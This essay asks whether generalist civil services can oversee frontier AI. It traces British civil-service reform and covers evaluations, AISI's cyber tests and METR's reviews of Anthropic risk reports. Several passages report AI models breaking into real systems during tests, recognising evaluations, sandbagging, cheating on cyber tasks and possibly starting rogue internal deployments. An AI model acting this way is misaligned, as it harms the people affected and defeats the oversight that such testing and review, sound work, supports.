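# Whether generalist civil services can build the technical capacity to oversee frontier AI

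## Generalist civil services, frontier AI and the question of oversight

A generalist civil service is a career bureaucracy that recruits people for general ability and moves them between unrelated posts. Britain has the best-known one. An official there might spend two years on school funding and three on fisheries, then take a job in technology policy. India and Japan have their own versions.

Since 2023 some of these officials have had to deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build. A developer might claim that its new model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, that its safeguards will hold, or that the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Somebody in government then has to decide whether to believe the claim. Technical capacity is a government's ability to examine such claims itself and reach a judgment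 it can defend.

For over a century, British reformers have questioned, often in much the same words, whether generalist civil servants can handle technical work. The generalists had better answers than the reformers tended to admit.

### Where the all-rounder came from

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, British politicians gave out many government posts as favours. Stafford Northcote, a future Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Charles Trevelyan, the senior official at the Treasury, attacked the practice in a short report of 1854. They wrote that public employment appealed chiefly to "the unambitious, and the indolent or incapable". They wanted competitive examinations, promotion on merit and easy movement of officials between departments. In *New development*, a short history of the argument, Collins (2025) traces generalism to this idea of free movement.

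The European revolutions of 1848 worried the reformers, as patronage did. Trevelyan later recalled that the revolutions "gave us a shake", a remark that the historian Heather Ellis quotes. Even so, governments took another 15 years to carry out the main recommendations in full, according to the Civil Service blog's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015).

Hiring on merit does not require all-rounders, since a state can also select engineers by examination. *The Administrators* (1964), a Fabian Society pamphlet by left-leaning reformers, traces the choice of all-rounders to Victorian businessmen. In its account, they hated aristocratic patronage but also distrusted a strong central state, and did not want it staffed by officials as energetic as themselves. They wanted "a corps of reliable umpires". Umpires have to be honest and fair, and a state that mostly set rules for other people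 could manage with officials who had never built or run anything. The pamphlet has little direct evidence of what the businessmen wanted, but its explanation fits the service they got.

The theory came from the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay, whose committee was reforming recruitment to the civil service of British India at about the same time. The committee argued that men who had studied subjects unrelated to any profession until 21 or 22 would generally outdo, in every profession, those who had specialised at 18. Northcote and Trevelyan did not quite agree, and saw possible advantages in newer, more relevant subjects such as geography and political economy. *The Civil Service* (1968), the report of a government inquiry led by Lord Fulton, says that people lost sight of this difference as the two services grew.

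In colonial India, administrators ruled, and the specialists who ran the railways and engineering works ranked below them. Independent India kept much of this arrangement. Its Indian Administrative Service recruits through a national examination, puts young officers in charge of local districts, and then moves them between departments in the states and the central government. Japan's ministries each hire their own graduates and rotate them every few years, mostly within the same ministry, so officials get to know a whole policy field over a career but seldom stay long with one subject. This system is less generalist than Britain's and is close to what Lord Haldane's committee on the machinery of government recommended for Britain in 1918, which was that officials specialise in the work of their department. According to Collins, this was the first official recognition that officials should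 specialise in anything, and it is perhaps the least influential of Haldane's recommendations today.

### The attack of 1968

By the 1960s the British state was running nationalised industries, buying complex weapons and choosing between coal and nuclear power. In a pamphlet, the Fabian Society claimed that the civil service had been good at setting up social insurance but was "thoroughly at sea" in energy policy. It also thought the service was bad at most work involving new technology, though its large-scale use of computers was an exception.

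Harold Wilson's Labour government set up the Fulton inquiry in 1966. It mainly criticised the ideal of the "gifted layman", who moves often from job to job and can take a practical view of any problem, whatever the subject. Key people rarely stayed in a post for more than two or three years. As a result, the Fulton Committee said, administrators often had to advise on subjects they did not sufficiently understand, and took decisions "whose significance they do not fully grasp". The committee added that shallow knowledge also hinders useful contact with experts inside and outside government. This matters a good deal for AI, because an official who knows nothing of a field has trouble working out whom to ask, and more trouble judging whether a confident answer is a good one.

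Britain's civil service had plenty of specialists. The committee's staffing figures for 1968 show about 132,000 professional, scientific and technical staff in a service of some 472,000. The Administrative Class, the generalists at the top, numbered 2,700. The problem was that specialists often worked in a separate hierarchy, while a parallel group of administrators controlled policy and money. Whitehall's phrase for the principle, as a member of Fulton's consultancy team recalled in the New Statesman, was "the expert on tap, but not on top". This arrangement slowed decisions, and frequently nobody had clear authority over the whole job.

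The service could hire quickly when ministers wanted it to, going from 19 economists in 1963 to 106 in 1967. Getting them into positions of responsibility was harder. The Fabian Society counted about five economists at the rank of assistant secretary or above across four central economic departments in 1964.

Fulton's committee wanted specialists to have management training and bigger jobs, and it wanted administrators to specialise early in their careers, in either economic and financial work or social policy. It left room for further groups, but even these critics did not propose a scientific or technical track for administrators. They suggested that the big technical departments might need a chief scientist or engineer near the top.

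The proposal that lasted was a single grading structure for the whole service. Collins finds this ironic, because the structure was partly meant to let staff cross professional boundaries more easily, and so it encouraged them to move between very different kinds of work. The plan to stop recruiting generalist administrators was never carried out. Lord Maude's 2023 review, *Governance and Accountability in the Civil Service*, found that Fulton's complaints about generalists and constant job changes "all constantly recur". In February 2025 Tamara Finkelstein, the head of the civil service's policy profession, announced the "end of the generalist", but Collins, who compares the generalist to a cat with nine lives, was not convinced.

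Fulton's report is not neutral evidence, though. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Official History of the British Civil Service*, its author, Rodney Lowe, is scathing about the report's quality. The inquiry grew out of a national loss of confidence after the Suez crisis of 1956, when both Left and Right found the civil service a convenient scapegoat. The report's staff figures and its account of separate hierarchies are sound enough without the rhetoric. Its claim that generalists caused bad policy is much harder to establish, because there was no engineer-run Whitehall for comparison.

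### What generalists are good for

Lord Simey, a professor on the Fulton committee, dissented. He did not accept that the service was a home for amateurs. He wrote that Treasury administrators had built up "an immense amount of expert knowledge" on the job, and that the majority gave too much weight to the qualifications people have when they join. He also cited critics who thought the service had hired too many economists too quickly to use them well.

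Simey's best argument is that ministers and parliamentary committees are not experts, so somebody has to turn a technical finding into a choice they can make and answer for. Specialists can learn to do this, but few have had the practice.

Generalists are also good at coordination. The Fulton Committee conceded that frequent moves make administrators proficient at operating the machinery of government. A decision about a dangerous AI model would probably involve the security services, the departments for science and trade, and the prime minister's office. An official who has worked in several of these places knows who can block a decision and who has to sign it. Britain relied on this skill in 2023 when it set up the Frontier AI Taskforce, its first team of frontier AI researchers. The team's director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office and had earlier worked on Brexit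 and on Covid strategy. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said he brought a talent for recruiting and shaping teams.

Another argument for rotation is neutrality. Sir William Armstrong, then head of the civil service, wrote in *Permanent Civil Servants and temporary politicians* (1970) that foreigners were intrigued by the paradox that the same officials serve the state permanently and also serve whichever party is in power. An official with no attachment to a particular doctrine or programme can do this more easily. But the argument supports permanent jobs and hiring on merit better than it supports rotation, since a government chemist can serve ministers of either party for thirty years without changing subject.

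Defenders of the generalist also worry about narrow professional interests, because specialists pick up the assumptions of their field and often make friends in it. If they came from the industry they oversee, or hope to work there next, they risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the companies it is supposed to check. Moving officials between posts breaks these ties. In a hostile account, the New Statesman said Whitehall moved its officials every two years "on the basis that knowing too much would cloud their judgement". The worry has some merit, and probably more in AI than in most fields, since so much of the relevant experience comes from a handful of companies. But moving officials around has a weakness, because an official who cannot follow a technical argument depends on whoever explains it, and quite often that will be the company.

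Simey concluded that government needs both kinds of people, and that the problem is "one of relationships and responsibilities". Fulton's majority would have put it more strongly, but their proposals do not really contradict his conclusion.

### What the company knows

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the best-known developers of frontier AI. Their models are very large collections of numbers. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well and then responds usefully to requests. Nobody programs a model's abilities line by line, so even its developers have to test it to find out what it can do. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Pre-deployment testing means evaluations that outsiders run before a model's public release.

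The developer starts with nearly every advantage over the government. It knows what data went into the model and what went wrong in training. It has the model weeks or months before anyone else, and has internal versions the public may never see. It also chooses which tests to run, how rigorously to test, and which results to publish. An official without special access sees only the finished product and a document about it. The developer's own knowledge has gaps, sometimes large ones, but the official cannot tell from the document where they are.

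The Frontier AI Taskforce described the danger as companies "marking their own homework". When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, he found that the responsible department had only one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants, and that researcher had put a PhD on hold to take the job. One researcher is very few, although the Taskforce was recruiting at the time and had reason to make the starting point look stark.

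*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay on the US federal government's slow uptake of AI, lists scarce technical talent among the causes. Vaintrob warns that a government without experienced staff, or without the means to compare companies' products, becomes more open to private influence, and that companies could use their position as suppliers to evade oversight. This is mostly a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible and does not require bad faith, because officials who cannot check an answer will tend to accept it.

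### Ways to get expertise

A government that lacks specialists has several ways to get them, or to get the use of them.

- An **in-house technical unit** is a team of specialists whom the state employs to test, research and advise.
- **Secondment** is a temporary posting of a specialist from another employer, who expects to go back there.
- **Outsourcing** means paying an outside body to do technical work for the government.
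- **Delegation** means letting the regulated company, or a body it pays, carry out checks on the regulator's behalf.

A department that outsources technical work still needs enough expertise of its own to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify, supervise and judge the work it pays for. Prospect's *Don't underestimate role of intelligent customer* made this point after a Cabinet Office minister, Oliver Letwin, had praised the art of the generalist. Prospect is a union that represents government specialists, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is right. A department that cannot judge a company's tests will not find it much easier to judge a contractor's.

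In practice, organisations mix these methods. In its first 11 weeks, the Frontier AI Taskforce hired its own researchers, took two people on secondment from a non-profit, and partnered with outside testers and a cybersecurity firm. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept a post at Oxford.

Three public bodies now do most of the work relevant to overseeing frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of the Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISSI is the US government's AI testing centre. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in 2026. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

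### The question

Whether a generalist civil service can oversee frontier AI depends on whether it can acquire specialists, keep them, and act on what they find. Most officials can go on doing their current work, as long as some people in the government can examine a safety claim properly and decision-makers listen to them.

A government can fail at any of these steps while doing well at the others. It might hire excellent researchers but lose them within two years to the companies they were checking, or keep them but ignore their reports. In 1968 the British government had about 132,000 professional and technical staff, yet according to Fulton it still left many decisions to people who did not fully understand them. So the number of AI researchers a government employs is weak evidence of its technical capacity. A better sign would be a case in which officials told a company that its evidence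 did not support its claim and could show why, and the government then acted on that finding.

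## What it takes to judge an AI company's safety claim

When a developer calls the risk from a model acceptably low, it is usually relying on four narrower claims: that the model lacks some dangerous ability, that its safeguards stop people from misusing it, that it does not pursue aims its makers never intended, and that the company follows its own safety procedures. Checking these claims takes different people. A virologist can help establish whether a model could assist with a biological weapon, but is of little use for checking procedures, which an experienced auditor might do well.

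The first job is often to work out what the company is claiming. Cotra (2026) complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does at least split its argument about unintended aims into eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, so an official can dispute a specific one.

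### Four kinds of claim

Companies offer test results to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, defines the purpose of these tests as establishing whether a model could, for example, help somebody develop a biological weapon or mount an advanced cyberattack. A single success shows that the model has the ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. A model that succeeds one time in ten will still fail ten runs in a row about 35% of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying. A model may also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing power.

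The tests can also be too easy. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did well enough that METR said it would need more hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, not on the tests alone.

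To check such a claim, an outsider needs experts in the dangerous subject, engineers who can get a model to perform at its best, and plenty of computing power. Ideally, they would also have a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

When a company claims that its safeguards work, a single breach counts against the claim, but a failed attack may only mean that the attackers were not good enough. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists five current practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model further to behave safely, monitoring how people use it, restricting who can use it, and testing it before release. The company's evidence is mostly its own attempts to get past these defences. To check that evidence, outsiders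 have to attack the system as a determined adversary would, which takes specialist skill.

AISI has a team that tests the safeguards on AI models. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that the team has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. It needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The time matters because a safeguard that takes experts six hours to get past may still stop most people. Officials should also ask whether the safeguard was in place at all. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts Anthropic's disclosure in August that one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse had left a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. An outside attacker might have stumbled on that gap, but somebody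 with the company's operating records could have looked for it directly.

The hardest claim to check is that a model has no unintended aims, known as misalignment. Anthropic's case against hidden misalignment has four strands: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. An outsider with access to the model can repeat the behavioural tests. AISI's researchers cannot check the analysis of training in the same way, because they do not receive information about how companies train their top models. There is also no settled method for checking whether a model is misaligned. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to do well on the published alignment tests.

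Testers sometimes find important evidence by accident. In the summer of 2026, AISI tested Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A tester who recorded only whether the model found the data would have missed this more important result.

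The remaining task is to check whether the company followed its own procedures. By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier AI, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies set capability thresholds at which a company promises stronger precautions, and cover when it will test, when it would halt, and who is accountable. Checking compliance takes documents, dates and interviews with staff, and a good civil servant can do much of this work. For example, Anthropic's August report included updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and a civil servant wouldn't need a PhD to ask which version applied on a given day.

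Whether a model has crossed a threshold is a technical question, though. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and a lot of other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A generalist could have confirmed that the threshold existed and that the company had considered it, and still missed that the models might have crossed it.

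### From reading to inspection

An outsider can look at any of these claims more or less closely.

| Level of scrutiny | What the outsider does | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Checks whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and what has changed since the last report | An able generalist with enough time |
| Questioning the method | Asks how many runs the company did, who chose the tasks, and what result would have changed its mind | A trained generalist can ask; a specialist has to judge the harder answers |
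| Rerunning tests | Repeats the company's tests on the same model | Engineers with access to the model and computing power |
| Designing new tests | Builds tasks that the company did not choose | Specialists in AI and in the dangerous subject |
| Inspecting internal records | Examines logs, unpublished results and working practices, and interviews staff | Auditors or investigators working with AI researchers |

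The 186-page August report shows that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", a change a minister should hear about. But even careful reading cannot reveal what a company has left out. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was true but gave readers the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

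Questioning the method is more useful, and generalists can do more of it than they might expect. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk from automated research. METR had some non-public material, but asking whether an argument supports its conclusion is ordinary work for a Treasury official. Officials now have some help with the technical side too. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that an international network of government AI institutes, with ten members including the UK, the US and the EU, completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. An official could go through the guidance and ask the company about each point.

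A generalist official can ask the first questions about a test but soon can't judge the answers. Suppose the official asks why the company did only ten runs, and the company replies that the results varied little and more runs would have added nothing. That answer may be good or bad, and it takes someone who has run such tests to tell which.

An outsider who reruns a company's tests catches mistakes and exaggeration but repeats any flaw in the tests' design. Building new tests avoids that problem but takes much longer.

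Inspecting an AI company can reveal things that no test of its public products can. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information on how staff used and monitored them. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very robust.

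Other researchers want to make this sort of access routine. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. The evaluators would look first at how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned. Without a legal right to such access, they depend on the company's consent.

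Access to a company's records creates a problem of volume. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during some cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done, and reported three incidents. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic found these while assembling material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found nothing else as serious. An inspector with this many records has to use software, probably AI, and needs to know how that software can miss things. The fourth incident is also fairly good evidence for outside scrutiny,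 because Anthropic found it while preparing files for an outsider.

### AISI's test of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A sceptical official might have wondered whether this was partly marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to release also makes it sound impressive. AISI was the only government body outside the US with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

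AISI used two kinds of test. The simpler ones were puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours.

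Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that AISI could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into this failure, because the model got stuck on the ordinary computing parts.

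This is about as good as government testing has been. AISI checked the danger for itself and gave network defenders something specific to act on. But the six days somewhat understate the work involved, because AISI had been tracking the hacking abilities of AI since 2023, and had built the simulation and run other models through it before Mythos Preview arrived. A government that hired ten excellent researchers on the day of the announcement would have had no comparable test to run.

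Anthropic's claim was also the easier kind to check. It had said that the model was dangerous, and three complete attacks were enough to confirm that. If Anthropic had said that the model could not carry out such an attack, ten failed attempts would have supported a much weaker conclusion. The success rate is also uncertain, because three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

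Results like these also go out of date quickly. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage cyber challenges, according to a summary by techUK, a trade association. Four months later that was no longer true. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The model's name had not changed, and AISI noted that later versions of the same model can change estimates of its capabilities. An official using an evaluation should therefore check which version of the model it covers.

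### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Unlike the Mythos test, which dealt with an ability, METR's October 2026 review dealt with Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. The three METR researchers ran no new tests, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and described their review as "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

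Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

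The reason the risk is low matters more here than METR's agreement with the company. Good safeguards may keep the risk low when the next model arrives. But if the risk is low because the models are not yet capable enough, every improvement reduces the safety margin, and Anthropic's models were improving fast. An official who read the reasons would have asked when the company next planned to check, rather than treating the matter as settled because METR agreed.

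Anthropic published its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), alongside a review by METR. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR acknowledged that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have had it.

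The October review has weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed it, although the company made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers also had only Anthropic's own account to go on. Even so, the review shows how much specialists can learn from a fuller document. A generalist reading the same document would have seen the same examples but would probably have struggled to say what they implied about the monitoring.

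Whether a low risk of catastrophe is acceptable is a separate question, on which AI researchers have no special authority. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that the government must make such decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them. They also found that the UK had not defined which harms and risks it would accept. Ministers and their generalist advisers could define these without hiring more AI researchers. Until they do, the company making a safety claim can largely decide for itself what counts as a low risk.

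### Why tests mislead

A model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case good results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. METR raised this problem in its March review and suspected that the company's tests had missed some misbehaviour. Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own August report, conceding that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

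In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent in a sealed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred a staff member's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model might use such knowledge to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

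A model's belief that it is in a test can itself cause problems. In the four break-ins Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. It is hard to judge how much a break-in under those conditions reveals about the model's aims, and the answer depends on transcript details that only a specialist is likely to interpret well.

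Cheating and limits on computing power are more mundane sources of distortion. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that cheats may look more skilled than it is, so somebody has to read what it did as well as count its successes. AISI also let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, per attempt at its simulated attack. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. A company could report a lower but accurate score by setting a lower limit, and an official who did not know to ask about the limit might not find out.

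Testing can also do harm. After the runs in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the work could resume. So a government that wants its own testers also needs security engineers to contain the models they test. AISI had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, but a smaller state might not have a similar body to ask.

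### Risks before the release test

Most outside testing has focused on models that are about to go on sale. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, suggests that testing at that point is now too late for some risks. The institute said that progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, especially because risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself".

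*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes how AI companies' staff already use new models before release. A model that writes a company's code or helps train its successor could do damage inside the company without reaching a customer. Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model, identified only as "Model 2". A government that tests only the models companies are about to sell would not have examined it.

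For a release test, a government mainly needs people who can measure a model. To judge risks during development, it needs people who understand how a frontier AI company works day to day, because those risks depend on what the company lets its AI agents access, how well it monitors them, and whether anyone would notice if they did something they shouldn't. Few people have gained that understanding without working at such a company.

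AISI said in the same paper that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers. It wants to work with them on good practice that might later become formal standards. That may be sensible while the methods are so immature, but it leaves the timing of outside scrutiny largely to the companies. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the announcement in April. AISI published its findings quickly, but by then nearly seven weeks, possibly more, had passed since Anthropic's staff could first use the model.

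## How recruitment, pay and job rotation limit specialist knowledge

People who understand frontier AI companies usually work for one or could do so. To hire them, a government has to use a personnel system built mainly to prevent favouritism and control costs. In Britain, the government loses some of these specialists at each stage of that system, from the grading of a job to the next promotion.

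### From advertisement to first day

A British department normally grades a job before advertising it, and the grade largely determines the pay. If the pay is too low to attract a specialist, the easiest remedy is to raise the job's grade, which confuses technical skill with seniority. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, an annual review by a London think tank, calls this grade inflation. It counts 132% more officials in the two grades just below the senior civil service than in 2010, though some of that growth came from policy work on Brexit and the pandemic.

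The department must then usually hold a fair and open competition, which means advertising the job and choosing the best applicant on merit. But good AI researchers normally start a job about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates hiring in the British civil service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that the EU AI Office takes several months to hire and that some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited.

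Nationality rules further reduce the pool of candidates. The European Commission requires its staff to be EU citizens and faces political pressure to keep a balance among the 27 member states. This restricts recruitment more in AI than in a field like farm policy, because many of the best European researchers have moved to the United States or London. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offers technical jobs and visas to people of almost any nationality, although applicants for non-technical jobs must meet the ordinary civil service rules.

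Security vetting limits this openness. Not every AISI job requires it, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest, Developed Vetting, requires ten or more. In July 2026 AISI asked applicants for one security engineering job to have lived in the UK for the past five years. In an advertisement for a post on chemical and biological risks, AISI warned that Developed Vetting was "largely restricted to UK nationals" and that this overrode its general nationality policy (IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist*). So the UK has one of its smallest pools of candidates for checking AI companies' claims about biological weapons, which are among the most important they make. Dropping the vetting would be hard, though, because these researchers may handle material that could help someone build such a weapon.

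The shortage of specialists extends well beyond AI. In January 2025 the UK government's *State of digital government review* found that digital and data staff made up about 5% of the civil service, compared with benchmarks of 6% for other governments and 8% to 12% for regulated private industries. Departments filled only about half of the digital jobs they advertised in 2024, down from around 80% in 2020. The review identified pay as the main cause. Pay was 35% below the private sector for cybersecurity staff and 36% below for technical architects, but only 10% below for software developers.

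A newer government page, *Elevate leadership, invest in talent*, puts the digital share of central government staff at around 6%, and ministers want it to reach 10%. These figures are only a rough guide to AI expertise because they include project managers and people who run websites, so a department could reach 10% without employing anyone able to test a frontier model. The review found about two technical staff for every non-technical one in digital teams, compared with four to one in the best private companies.

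### Moving on to move up

Until 2010 most civil servants got a pay rise every year regardless of performance. The government then ended these automatic rises to save money, according to the Institute for Government's *The government is right to want to reduce civil service turnover*. Since then, an official who wants a substantial rise has generally had to find another job. Departments set much of their own pay, so the better-paid job may well be in another department. In Civil Service World's *We need a sensible conversation about pay and career paths*, Emma Norris, the institute's deputy director, described departments as "cannibalising one another for talent".

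Officials change roles partly for money, but also because they learn that staying in one role looks bad. *First degree churn* (Sasse, 2019) quotes an official who was told after 18 months in a role to move on or risk being considered a "dud". Specialists who stay may have few senior posts to aim for. At the time of the January 2025 review, only four central government departments had a digital leader on their executive committee.

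Sasse wrote that article to introduce the best-known study of the problem, the Institute for Government's *Moving on* (2019). *Moving on* found that several departments, including the Treasury, were losing a quarter of their staff each year, and that the Treasury's welfare team had changed almost entirely in three years. It estimated that excessive turnover costs up to £74 million a year in recruitment, training and lost output. That is a small sum, less than £200 per civil servant. The loss of knowledge is probably more serious, but nobody has a good way to estimate its cost.

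The think tank later corrected its finding that senior civil servants stay in a post for less than two years on average. The figure actually measured how long they had been in their current post so far. If every official stayed for exactly four years, and moves were spread evenly over time, the average official at any given moment would have been in post for two years. The data are therefore compatible with typical stays of nearly four years, and people who quote the uncorrected version may be overstating turnover.

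Recorded turnover has also fallen. In 2023/24, 12.7% of officials left the civil service or moved between departments. Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls* reports that 5.2% moved between departments, a record, partly because the government had just created three new ones. The total fell to 8.9% in 2024/25. The Institute for Government warns against treating this fall as a solution, because recruitment freezes had left officials with fewer jobs to move to. In August, Markson (2026) reported in *Civil Service Statistics* that 6.9% of officials left the civil service in 2025/26, the lowest rate in five years. This figure excludes moves between departments, so it is not comparable with the 8.9%.

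None of these figures includes moves within a department, for which there are no public data. An official who switched from AI to broadband inside the science and technology department would not be counted. The Institute for Government's *Staff turnover in the civil service* says these internal moves far outnumber transfers between departments. They also matter most here, because an official can spend ten years in one department without working on any subject for more than two.

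An official who needed nine months to learn a post and left after 24 would spend 37.5% of the posting learning the job. In a team of four such officials with staggered start dates, an average of 1.5 would still be learning at any moment. Staying for four years would halve the share to 18.75%. Sasse thinks most people take about a year to become fully productive, in which case learning would take up half of a two-year posting.

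This calculation slightly overstates the loss, because newcomers do some useful work while they learn. If their output rose steadily from nothing to normal over the nine months, the department would lose only 4.5 months of work, or about 19% of the posting. But staff working on AI have to keep learning after that, because the technology keeps changing. Within about a year, models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them. Someone who had followed the subject throughout could quickly work out what had changed, but a newcomer would first have to learn what the puzzles were.

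The remedies are fairly well known. The digital profession already lets its best performers earn more each year without changing jobs, and the Foreign Office sets minimum terms for some roles and has some of the lowest turnover in Whitehall. The civil service has also introduced expected minimum stays for newly advertised senior jobs, but these are not contractual. Aiming only for longer stays would be a mistake. According to the January 2025 review, digital teams often have long-serving staff and low turnover, and this, combined with weak rewards for good work, may be driving the best people out of government.

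### When officials choose to become experts

An official who expects to move soon has little reason to study a subject deeply. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models the choice of whether to become an expert mathematically, with a legislature and an official interacting over two periods. In each period, the legislature decides how much freedom to give the official, who then picks a policy within those limits. The outcome also depends on circumstances that only an expert can foresee. The official can become an expert in the first period, but this takes effort.

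Gailmard and Patty model two types of official. "Zealots" care about policy outcomes, while "slackers" care only about their own pay and effort, and the legislature cannot tell them apart. Gailmard and Patty assume that by the second period the official could earn more outside government, that at least some of the expertise is useful only in the job, and that the government cannot pay a bonus for acquiring it. They also assume that the official and the legislature disagree somewhat about policy, and that zealots would find expertise worth acquiring over two periods but not over one.

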